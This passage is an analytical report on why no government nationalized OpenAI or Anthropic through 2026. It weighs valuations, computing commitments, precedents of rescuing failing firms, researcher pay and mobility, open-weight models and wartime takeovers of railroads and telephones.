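There was also no stable price to put in a nationalization bill. Anthropic's shares touched $73.85 on November 25, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and closed at $126 nine days later. The cost of buying the company rose by nearly $700 billion in that time.

A new owner would also have taken on the running costs, which differed greatly between the two companies. Anthropic's amended securities filing of November 2, 2026 showed third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss was $23.29 billion, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. OpenAI publishes no accounts, but Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its adjusted operating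 loss at $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of share-based pay.

At that rate, the owner of both companies would have needed to provide about $45 billion a year. A government that had bought all the shares would presumably have had to pay employees cash instead of shares, bringing the total closer to $55 billion. For comparison, the president's budget for fiscal 2026 requested $181.4 billion for all federal research and development, including weapons and medicine, according to the Congressional Research Service.

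Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* lists the largest amounts as about $161 billion of equipment leases linked to the chipmaker Broadcom, $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's xAI, and $110 billion to Amazon. The total excludes another $125 to $150 billion that Anthropic planned to spend on Google's chips, because that deal has no fixed dollar amount. A government that bought Anthropic would have taken on these commitments, including those to its new competitors Google and xAI.

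Adding these commitments to the purchase price, as the table does, overstates the economic cost. Investors knew about the contracts when they valued the shares, so the price already reflects them, and the payments buy computing power that Anthropic sells to customers. The company could also cover the first year of payments itself, with $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and another $107.3 billion from its listing. But the total is a fair measure of what Congress would have had to guarantee, because the contracts would have remained in force even if customers had left after the takeover and the revenue had disappeared.

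jhallard's essay on nationalizing a laboratory describes how that might happen. In its invented scenario, government pressure on Anthropic makes investors nervous, the company's valuation falls, new money becomes hard to raise, and the computing contracts start to look unaffordable. The government ends up guaranteeing them, and so pays to rescue a company that its own threats had weakened. Events in 2026 offer a partial check on this. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February and then formally labeled it a risk to the military's supply chain. In May the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO*. Investors were evidently not put off by a quarrel over contract terms, although an attempt to take the whole company might have frightened them more.

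### Cheaper years and cheaper methods

The prices above are very recent. The next table gives approximate valuations based on investment rounds and share sales, except for Anthropic's December 2026 valuation, which is based on its stock market price.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $14 billion | Founded that year |
| First half of 2023 | $29 billion | $4 billion |
| Spring 2025 | $300 billion | $61.5 billion |
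| Autumn 2025 | $500 billion | $183 billion |
| Spring 2026 | $852 billion | $965 billion |
| November and December 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $1.66 trillion |

In 2021 the US government could have bought OpenAI for about the cost of one aircraft carrier. Anthropic had no revenue when it began selling Claude in early 2023, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026). As late as spring 2025, Euro2day's *Anthropic* reports, investors valued the company at $61.5 billion, and Congress has exceeded that sum in many emergency spending bills. Price therefore cannot explain why no government bought a laboratory in 2021 or 2023, and it probably cannot explain why none did in early 2025.

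Comparing countries doesn't support the cost explanation either. France didn't buy Mistral, although it could have afforded to. Investors valued the company at €11.7 billion in September 2025, and two years earlier the French government had finished paying nearly €10 billion for the last 16 percent of EDF, the national electricity company.

By late 2026 the price was a much more serious obstacle. In a June Reuters column, Mike Dolan cited the historian Nicholas Mulder's estimate that governments worldwide have taken over more than half a trillion dollars of assets since 2020, the biggest wave of nationalizations since the 1970s. OpenAI and Anthropic together would have cost nearly six times that amount.

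The government could have paid the $2.9 trillion price in bonds instead of cash, as Britain did when it nationalized its railways in 1948 and France did with its banks and industrial groups in 1982. Borrowing the full price would have added less than a tenth to the federal debt, and the government would have owned two valuable companies in exchange. Investors might have demanded higher interest on the new debt, and the companies might have lost value under public ownership. Still, comparing the price with a single year's budget makes the purchase look harder than it was.

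The government could also have tried to get shares without paying for them. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax, payable in shares, that would take half of the largest AI companies' stock. The administration was meanwhile discussing whether companies might hand over smaller stakes voluntarily. The companies would certainly have challenged a compulsory transfer in court as a taking of property. Still, politicians from both parties were proposing public stakes when the companies were most expensive. The high valuations seem to have encouraged them, since they wanted to share the gains with the public.

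Taking control of a lab would have cost less than buying it. According to The Tech Portal, the founders' voting majority at Anthropic comes from a single special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another that elects four of the seven directors. A law that transferred those two shares, and overrode anything in the company's charter that might cancel their powers, would have given the government control of Anthropic while Amazon, Google and the public kept their stock. Nobody knows what a court would have made the government pay for the two shares, but they are a small part of $1.66 trillion. OpenAI is similarly vulnerable through the foundation that controls it, whose holding was worth about $167 billion.

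The government might have rented a laboratory instead of buying it. When it ran the railroads during the First World War, it paid the owners rent, which Congress based on each railroad's average operating income over the three years before the takeover. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, only in the second quarter of 2026, so its three-year average would have been a loss and the rent zero. A court would surely have rejected that. But the example shows that the government need not pay a company's full stock-market value, even one in the trillions, to run it for two or three years.

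The price was therefore a real obstacle to an outright purchase in 2026, and to little else.

### Governments usually took over companies that were failing

Peacetime takeovers in market democracies have very often happened when a large company ran out of money, no private buyer would take it, and the government decided it could not let the company close. Both arguments about money mostly leave out this pattern.

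| Company | What went wrong | What the government did | When it sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls-Royce, Britain, 1971 | A new jet engine cost far more than its fixed-price contract with the American aircraft maker Lockheed allowed, and the company went into receivership | Bought the engine business from the receiver and left the car business for private buyers | 1987 |
| Conrail, United States, 1976 | Penn Central, the largest railroad in the Northeast, went bankrupt in 1970, and several smaller railroads also failed | Merged the bankrupt lines into a new company, put in about $7 billion over several years and came to hold 85 percent of the shares | 1987 |
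| Royal Bank of Scotland, Britain, 2008 | The bank came close to running out of cash during the financial crisis | Put in £45.5 billion in stages and at one point held 84 percent | Sold its last shares in 2025 |
| General Motors, United States, 2009 | Car sales collapsed, and the company could not pay its debts | Provided about $50 billion, most of which became a 61 percent stake in the company that emerged from bankruptcy | Sold its last shares in 2013, at a loss of more than $10 billion |

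None of these governments had set out to own the company. Edward Heath's Conservatives came to power in 1970 promising not to prop up failing businesses, and within a year they nationalized Rolls-Royce, whose engines the Royal Air Force and many airlines depended on. The owners had little power to resist because their shares were worth almost nothing. General Motors' old shareholders lost everything in its bankruptcy. Shareholders of the British bank Northern Rock also got nothing, after an independent valuer decided the bank would have been worthless without public support.

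Distress therefore made a company cheap, left its owners willing to sell or unable to refuse, and gave politicians who disliked public ownership a reason to accept it. None of this applied to the frontier laboratories. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and $15 billion more in November. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. In November it sold $26 billion of shares to other technology companies and $81.3 billion to the public, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together the two companies raised about $309 billion in nine months, as much as the Apollo program cost in today's money, though investors promised part of it in installments.

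State-owned funds also took part as ordinary investors. Qatar's fund joined Anthropic's September 2025 round, a group from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's November 2026 round, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, put $3 billion into xAI. These governments wanted returns and access to technology, and they could get both without taking control of the labs.

Governments have also taken over healthy companies. Oil-producing countries seized profitable foreign operations in the 1970s, and Britain's Labour governments twice nationalized steel when it was not in crisis. The nearest US case is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, which in 1939 bought the private utility it had been competing with. Financial health therefore does not protect a company from a government determined to own it. But a healthy company does not need a rescue, which is how reluctant governments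 become owners and how the US government usually did.

The industry showed signs of strain by the end of 2026. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but it settled for less and put off its stock-market listing. Its revenue in late November was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20 percent below its own target. Fitzgerald found that the free cash flow (cash left after capital spending) of the four largest hyperscalers had fallen by 70 percent in a year. Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at five large cloud companies was growing by about 70 percent a year, while cash from their operations was growing by only 23 percent, although all five remained profitable.

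If these trends continue, a rescue is possible in later years. Between 2020 and 2026 nobody needed one.

### OpenAI and the "backstop"

The closest anyone at a laboratory came to asking for a takeover was on November 5, 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking for ways to finance its enormous chip purchases. She suggested that banks, private equity and perhaps the government could contribute. She also described a federal guarantee, or "backstop", under which the government would repay the lenders if OpenAI could not, making the borrowing cheaper.

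The reaction was hostile, and within hours Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that her choice of word had confused matters. The next day David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out any federal bailout for AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not pay for companies' bad decisions. He also said that OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of spending over eight years while its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, which suggests why lenders might have liked a guarantee.

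The retraction was narrower than it sounded. A little over a week earlier, OpenAI had written to the White House to ask that an existing tax credit for chip factories also cover AI data centers and the companies that equip them, and to propose federal loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed guarantees for chip factories, but argued that these were different because they would help the whole industry.

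Nobody in this episode proposed public ownership, and a loan guarantee can lead to it only if the borrower fails and the government has to pay. The collapse of Rolls-Royce in 1971 also threatened Lockheed, whose new airliner needed a Rolls-Royce engine. The US government guaranteed $250 million of Lockheed's borrowing, a measure that passed the Senate by one vote. Lockheed eventually paid off the loans and stayed in private ownership.

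Sacks justified his refusal by arguing that the United States had at least five companies building frontier models, so if one failed, others would take its place. This was reasonable in 2025, because customers can switch chatbots far more easily than a city can replace its only freight railroad. It was less convincing a year later, when a collapse of Anthropic would have cost Broadcom, Google, Amazon and SpaceX hundreds of billions of dollars in expected business. jhallard's essay makes a similar point about the shock to the stock market. The government might then have had to choose between rescuing a laboratory and letting the damage spread to its suppliers, roughly the choice it faced with the carmakers in 2009.

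### Nationalizing the laboratories if investors gave up on them

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an August 2026 essay by security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, argues that the government should plan to take over the two companies if they fail, because their products would still be useful to the public. The essay says investors might conclude that the companies will never make enough money. Frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, competing models perform much alike, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind.

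The proposal would split each company in two. Research and product development would go to publicly run institutions modeled on the national laboratories and overseen by Congress. The computing centers would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional ownership and strictly regulated prices. Executives and investors would get no generous payoff, and salaries would fall to civil-service levels.

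The proposal fits the history of rescues well, since it asks the government to act only when the companies are cheap and have no other options. But if the laboratories fail because free models are nearly as good, the public already has most of what the government would be buying. Schneier and Sanders could answer that the free models depend on the expensive ones for many of their ideas, and that somebody has to keep paying to develop frontier models. They don't quite say this in their essay, and mainly argue that private companies put profit ahead of the public interest.

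The other weakness is the running cost. The essay notes that Congress already spends roughly $200 billion a year on research, and calls frontier AI a gap in that spending. Anthropic's computing contracts alone require $69.8 billion within twelve months, more than a third of that budget. Bankruptcy would let the government cancel some contracts, and Schneier and Sanders want fewer and smaller training runs anyway. A public laboratory that trained much less than its rivals would be cheaper, but it might not stay at the frontier for long.

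In any case, the condition they set was not met. Investors hesitated over OpenAI in the autumn, and Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price within a week of the listing, but by December 4 the shares were about 50 percent above that price.

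## Would a laboratory's researchers and knowledge have survived a takeover?

A common explanation for why no government took over a laboratory is that the staff could have resigned. A government that bought or seized a laboratory would have acquired its shares, contracts and model weights, but a laboratory's value lies largely in what a few thousand people know. Many of them come from abroad, several rivals would hire them immediately, and the government pays far less. On this account, a takeover would have left the state with an expensive company that soon fell behind.

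A second explanation is that seizing one company would not have given a government a monopoly. Google and others published the main methods behind today's models from 2017 onward, and other developers released strong open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Both are good reasons to think a takeover would have worked badly, but they explain why none happened only if the officials who could have ordered one believed them.

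### Knowledge that a government could not seize

jhallard, the former laboratory engineer, argues that frontier AI differs from steelmaking because nobody has a reliable recipe for it. Training runs succeed or disappoint for reasons that the staff often cannot explain. Researchers build up a sense of what to try next, much of which they never write down, and this tacit knowledge stays with them when they leave.

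The essay imagines a government forcing a laboratory to remove safety behavior from its model. Three or four important people resign within a month, probably beginning with the researchers who work on that behavior, but there is no mass walkout. The teams they leave have to reorganize, and everyone else works a little less hard. The government gets the model it demanded, but the work takes twice as long as usual, and the laboratory eventually falls behind its competitors.

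OpenAI's history supports part of this argument. In 2021 a group of its senior employees left without taking any weights and founded Anthropic, which was selling a competing model two years later. Meta's experience supports it too. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but, as jhallard notes, still did not rejoin the leaders. The people it hired were talented, but apparently they did not work together as well as the teams they had left.

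But laboratories often lose important people and keep going. In June 2026 Google lost two of its best-known researchers in one week (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the development of its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Four months later a Google model led the Arena ranking. That model must have depended a good deal on work done before June, so its ranking is imperfect evidence, but it suggests that a large laboratory can absorb a few painful departures, though nobody knows how many it could absorb at once.

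### Where the researchers came from

No laboratory publishes the nationalities of its research staff, so the best figures come from academic conferences. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers more than 10,000 authors with papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these authors, 34 percent worked in the United States, but only 13 percent had taken their first degree there. About 89 percent of those with American first degrees had stayed in the country. These figures imply that roughly two-thirds of the authors working in the United States took their first degrees elsewhere.

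A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, since many of these people will have become citizens. The sample also includes university researchers, but the few figures for companies are at least consistent with it. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers, all immigrants and seven born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). *High-Skilled Immigration*, from the Washington think tank the Institute for Progress, reports that 25 of the 42 American companies on a 2025 list of leading AI startups had at least one immigrant founder.

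A takeover could have driven these people away in two ways. First, the government normally gives security clearances only to citizens, so classifying a laboratory's research would have shut out many of its own researchers. An order in June 2026 briefly had a similar effect by barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from the company's top models, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Second, people who could have a career in another country have less reason to put up with a bad employer in this one.

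Immigration status could also have worked in the government's favor. A researcher on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after leaving a job to find a new sponsor or another legal basis for staying. jhallard suggests that officials could steer researchers from one laboratory to another by speeding up renewals for cooperative laboratories and slowing them for others. The threat would have been weaker against the most sought-after researchers, who could find a new sponsor within days.

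Most foreign researchers wanted to stay. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed a group of Chinese AI researchers in the United States and found 87 of them still at American institutions six years later, 41 of them in companies. Hostility between the two governments grew during those years, so political discomfort alone does not seem to push many people out.

### Pay and rival employers

The pay gap is the easiest part of the argument to measure. Federal law caps most civil-service salaries, and NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), from the nuclear regulator, shows the cap at $197,200. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026), from the federal personnel office, lists a limit of $228,000 for senior scientists. Even the top rate in OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026), for cabinet secretaries, is $253,100.

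TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* puts Anthropic's personnel costs at $1.711 billion for about 5,300 employees in one quarter of 2026, including about $1.1 billion in stock. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025.

| Pay | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| Cap on most civil-service salaries, 2026 | $197,200 |
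| Cap for senior federal scientists, 2026 | $228,000 |
| Anthropic, average cost per employee without stock | about $460,000 |
| Anthropic, average cost per employee with stock | about $1.3 million |
| OpenAI, average stock pay alone, 2025 | $1.5 million |

The two Anthropic figures are annualized from a single quarter and include payroll taxes and benefits, so they overstate what employees received. Pay also varies widely around the averages. By jhallard's estimate, a researcher in the top 1 percent may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th percentile. A federal salary would have been negligible compared with the pay of the people a laboratory most needed to keep.

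Employees also had a large financial stake in older share awards. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would have cost to exercise them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Holders had earned the right to exercise about half of that, and had to keep working there to earn the rest, which gave them a strong reason to stay. A takeover at a fair price might have removed that reason by paying everyone at once, unless the government spread the payments over several years.

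Rival employers were nearby, since most of the leading American laboratories are around San Francisco, and California law lets staff move freely between them. Fortune (2025), citing the venture capital firm SignalFire, reported that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the employees it hired in the previous two years, DeepMind 78 percent and OpenAI 67 percent. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI.

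Fortune (2026) cited data from the research firm Zeki showing that in mid-2023 Google DeepMind hired about 12 research and engineering staff for each one who left, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Over 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

These figures confirm that researchers can move and often do, but they also show that OpenAI stayed near the front while losing about a third of its recent hires.

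The clearest case of staff using this freedom came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had promised to hire them all. The board had acted within its legal powers, but it reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him. A board appointed by the government could have faced the same revolt. The threat worked, however, because a rich company was willing to employ everyone, and because many of the employees were about to sell shares whose value depended on OpenAI surviving. Microsoft would have been more reluctant to make that offer if OpenAI had been controlled by the US government, one of its largest customers.

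If the government had taken over every American laboratory at once, researchers would have had few rival employers at home, but they could still have gone to London, Paris or the Gulf. Washington has restricted work for foreign companies before without forcing anyone to work for the government. Since October 2022, export rules have barred Americans without a license from helping Chinese companies make advanced chips. Researchers were less likely to move to Chinese AI developers anyway, since those companies do not compete for the same pool of people, as Fortune (2026) observed in an article on staff leaving the startup Thinking Machines.

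### How staff reacted to military work

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract end.

The protests of 2026 concerned larger issues and had less effect. In late February, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own companies to refuse the same demands. OpenAI nevertheless agreed to supply models for the military's classified networks. It added explicit language against domestic surveillance after staff and users complained. Its head of robotics hardware, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal. In April several hundred Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn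 down classified military work, but Google went ahead with it.

Resigning is a much greater sacrifice than signing a letter, especially for someone whose shares have not yet vested, and few of the signatories left. Most of them wanted limits on what the military could do with the models and did not object to the government as a customer. Anthropic's staff had worked for more than a year on models for classified systems without any comparable protest. The most likely motive for a takeover, at least in early 2026, was to remove the limits the signatories wanted, so the government would have been taking over a laboratory for the purpose that its employees had most publicly opposed.

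By October 2026 some of this resistance was directed at the companies. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a revolt inside the frontier companies. Staff willing to defy founders they had chosen to work for would probably have defied a government appointee more readily, although those unhappy with their company might have welcomed a new owner.

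### The wartime laboratories

The Manhattan Project recruited a large share of the best physicists in the United States, but it is limited evidence that a government can keep scarce scientists, because its managers had advantages that no government had between 2020 and 2026.

The physicists on the Manhattan Project stayed mainly because of the war. Many feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and several of the most important were refugees from Europe. They also had few other places to go. Universities had cut back peacetime research, and the other large employers of physicists, such as the radar laboratory at MIT, were working for the government too. A young man who quit war work risked losing his exemption from the draft. Pay was a minor issue, because scientists at Los Alamos mostly earned about what their universities had paid them, and no company was offering them a hundred times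 more.

Even so, the scientists bargained over their conditions. General Groves, who ran the project, at first wanted the staff of Los Alamos to join the Army as officers. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists whom the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, badly wanted, objected that military rank would interfere with scientific judgment. Groves and Oppenheimer agreed to start with civilians, and Bacher accepted his post on the understanding that he would resign the day the laboratory became military, which never happened.

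Secrecy at Los Alamos was strict by the standards of a modern laboratory. Censors read the mail, families lived behind a guarded fence, and residents could not tell relatives what they were working on. Groves also wanted each scientist to know only what his own task required, but Oppenheimer persuaded him to let the scientific staff discuss the whole problem at a weekly meeting, because he thought the work would go faster. The rules for foreigners were fairly loose. Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, was legally an enemy alien until October 1942. This openness helped Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, pass the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

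Joseph Rotblat is usually named as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience, in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany had no bomb. When the war ended, most of the senior scientists at Los Alamos went back to universities within months. A government could therefore keep elite scientists in an isolated, secret laboratory for about three years, during a world war they supported. AI researchers in the early 2020s had no comparable reason to stay.

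### What was already public

For several years the laboratories published much of the knowledge a government might have wanted to seize. In 2017 Google researchers, including Noam Shazeer, published the transformer, the network design that nearly all current language models use. In 2020 OpenAI published a long account of how it had trained GPT-3, along with measurements of how performance improves as models grow. In 2022 DeepMind published a widely used formula for balancing the size of a model against the amount of text used to train it. A competent team with enough chips could build on all of this without hiring anyone from these laboratories.

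Leading laboratories began sharing less of their research in 2023. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published that March, left out the model's size, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), an Italian summary of an article in The Atlantic, reports an estimate that academics publish about 65 percent less after they move to industry. The research that companies still publish tends to cover safety rather than the abilities of their best models.

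Open-weight models made some knowledge of frontier AI public. Meta released its Llama models to researchers in February 2023, and the weights were circulating online within days. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that reasoned at close to the level of OpenAI's best public one, and explained how it had trained the model. Chinese developers have supplied most of the strongest open-weight models since then. These developers did not depend on people trained in America. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a Hoover Institution and Stanford study which found that China now produces frontier researchers who have never studied, worked or published abroad. The share of NeurIPS authors working in China rose from 27 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2025, according to Carnegie.

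### How far behind the open models were

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones depend on the method. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that open models trailed by about a year, and in October 2025 that the average lag had fallen to around three months. jhallard puts the lead of American laboratories over Chinese ones at about seven months in early 2026, a slightly different comparison because some Chinese models are closed.

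In the more recent Arena ranking of mid-October 2026, the best Chinese model, from Moonshot, was 37 points behind the Google model in first place. Moonshot has usually published the weights of its main models. On Arena's scale, a 37-point gap means that voters would prefer the Google model's answer about 55 times in 100. The ranking probably understates the gap on difficult technical work, because most voters ask questions that both models can answer well.

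Both kinds of measurement suggest that a government that seized the best laboratory would have gained a lead of months over models anyone could download. For comparison, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, even with Fuchs's help.

The open models may, however, have owed part of their quality to the closed ones. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic attributed 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue to customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other developers who trained their models on Claude's answers. On revenue of $33 billion in nine months, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. A state that took over a laboratory and closed its models to the public could have cut off this supply of training data, and the open models might then have fallen further behind. But The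 Cairo Review argues that government interference with American models makes customers abroad more interested in open models that Washington cannot switch off, especially Chinese ones.

Openness therefore explains the timing poorly. Research was most open from 2020 to 2022, when hardly any politician was considering a takeover, and by 2026 a laboratory had many more secrets worth taking. The argument also holds only if the government wanted a monopoly. Officials who wanted a particular model for the military, or wanted to keep a dangerous one away from criminals, could have had reason to control one laboratory even if its rivals were three months behind.

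### Keeping the managers and the pay

A government could have tried to keep a laboratory's researchers by taking ownership and changing very little else. The Treasury let executives run General Motors, and Truman's commerce secretary left the steel companies' presidents in charge of their mills. The state could have bought the shares, kept the chief executive and promised researchers the same pay. OpenAI's staff revolted in 2023 after the board fired their chief executive, so keeping him in place might have prevented a similar revolt after a takeover.

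Researchers also stay for reasons other than money. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026), a Brazilian account of reporting by Axios, lists access to computing power, influence over what the company builds and freedom to pursue one's own technical approach. A government with a large budget could have offered more computing power than any company, but would have found it harder to offer the same influence and freedom.

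The government could have worked around civil-service pay limits. They do not cover the contractors who run the Energy Department's laboratories, and Congress exempted the Tennessee Valley Authority, whose chief executive earns millions of dollars a year. Political opposition to high pay would have been harder to overcome. In 2009, when the government owned nearly 80 percent of the insurer AIG, the company paid $165 million in bonuses to the division whose trades had ruined it, to keep the people who understood those trades. Voters were furious, and the House passed a 90 percent tax on such bonuses by 328 votes to 93. The Senate let the bill drop, but a Treasury official later cut executive pay at AIG, General Motors and other rescued companies. At a nationalized laboratory, Congress would have been voting every year on salaries of more than a million dollars for thousands of public employees.

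A government that left everything as it was would also have gained little. It would presumably have taken the company over to change something, such as which uses the model refuses or who may buy it, and staff care about those decisions. The reply is strongest for an owner who wants only a share of the profits, but a minority stake would provide that.

Automation could eventually weaken the staff's position. Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint. jhallard points out that a government could control a laboratory of 15 executives supervising automated research much more easily than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, and that patient officials might wait. Some researchers seem to agree, since Exame reports that they are hurrying to earn what they can before AI makes their skills less rare. This had not happened yet,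 as Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026 while Claude was taking over most of the coding.

### Did officials hold back because of the researchers?

Researchers could not have stopped a seizure by quitting, but they could have reduced what the government gained from it. That risk would have deterred officials who wanted to lead the world in AI, if they foresaw it. It would have mattered much less to officials who wanted to use an existing model or shut a project down.

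Comparing countries gives little support to the argument that governments held back for fear of losing researchers. English courts enforce reasonable noncompete clauses, and DeepMind has used them, so its London researchers could not move to a competitor as freely as Californians. Britain did not take over DeepMind either, though it had other reasons to leave an American-owned company alone. China is the only country where analysts see the fear of losing researchers in official policy.

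American officials valued the researchers. In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden told agencies to make it easier for foreign AI experts to get visas, and in November 2025 President Trump defended skilled immigration on Fox News by saying the country lacked certain talents. Neither was discussing who should own the laboratories. When Trump ruled out nationalization in his interview with TIME, he gave no reason.

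The Trump administration's immigration policy suggests that keeping researchers happy was not a high priority. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a $100,000 fee on certain H-1B petitions, which the administration announced in September 2025 and courts later blocked. The administration then proposed a separate fee of $103,265. Anthropic's share filing warned investors that immigration policy might make it harder to recruit, and listed nationalization as another risk.

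After the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that some things were "simply more important than revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Davies was responding to the company's commercial complaints and did not mention its staff, some of whom had just lost access to the models they worked on.

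## Was there an emergency of the kind that led to past takeovers?

Apart from rescuing failing firms, the US government has seldom taken over companies except during wars such as the Second World War or after an attack. One explanation for the laboratories' independence is therefore that no comparable emergency involving AI occurred between 2020 and 2026. New models alarmed politicians several times, but the country never faced a disaster that seemed to require nationalizing a laboratory.

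### How earlier emergencies led to takeovers

The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, and by December its railroads could not handle the traffic heading for the Atlantic ports. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes a network close to collapse after years of bad management and strict limits on freight rates. President Woodrow Wilson took control of it on December 28. In *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* (1917), Wilson praised the railway executives who had tried to coordinate the lines themselves, but said they had failed because their committee had no power to compensate companies that lost income when traffic was moved to other lines.

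The government had a much weaker case for taking over the telephone and telegraph companies seven months later. Janson and Yoo count more than two dozen proposals in Congress for a public telegraph between 1871 and 1884, none of which became law. In January 1918, with the war on, a congressman introduced a bill for permanent government operation of the telephones, and it died in committee. In June he sponsored a version limited to the duration of the war. Wilson endorsed it, and the House passed it 222 to 4.

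The telephones were working normally before the takeover. Supporters of the resolution warned of spies and a possible strike by telegraph workers, and Wilson promised to use the power only if there was a strike. He signed the resolution on July 16 and ordered the takeover six days later. His postmaster general, Albert Burleson, who had wanted public ownership since 1913, ran the system for a year. Burleson raised rates and fell out with the unions, and the government still had to cover a loss of about $13 million.

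Radio may be a closer parallel to AI, because it was a young technology that the armed forces badly wanted. Wilson used a 1912 law to put it under the Navy on the day the United States declared war. The Navy absorbed more than 50 commercial stations and closed the rest. After the armistice it asked Congress for permanent control, but a House committee shelved the bill.

During the Second World War, the government seized companies in labor disputes more than four dozen times, according to *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020). Most of them made war supplies, but Montgomery Ward was a mail-order retailer, and its chairman, Sewell Avery, argued that the wartime labor laws did not apply to it. When Avery refused to renew a union contract in 1944, President Roosevelt sent officials to take over the Chicago headquarters, and soldiers carried Avery out of the building.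 In a Gallup poll, about 60 percent of Americans called the seizure a mistake. The government gave the company back in less than two weeks, then seized it again in December after another strike and kept it until October 1945.

The last case is airport screening, which Congress made a federal job after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Until then the airlines had hired the screeners. In a House debate that November, one member said Americans had every right to worry about the inadequate security at airports (Congressional Record, 2001). The private screeners were not entirely to blame, since federal rules had allowed passengers to carry short blades. The House at first passed a bill that left the work to contractors under federal control. PBS (2001) reported that the final version, which made the screeners federal employees, passed the House by 410 votes to 9 after the Senate had approved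 it unanimously. USINFO's *Bush Signs Aviation Security Bill into Law* (2001) reported that about 28,000 federal screeners were to replace the private ones within a year. This was not a nationalization in the strict sense, because the government took over the service but not the companies that had provided it.

| Takeover | Trigger | Legal basis | Duration | Did the owners get it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
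| Railroads | Wartime congestion | 1916 army spending law | December 1917 to March 1920 | Yes |
| Telephones and telegraphs | Fear of spies and a strike | Joint resolution of Congress, July 1918 | July 1918 to July 1919 | Yes |
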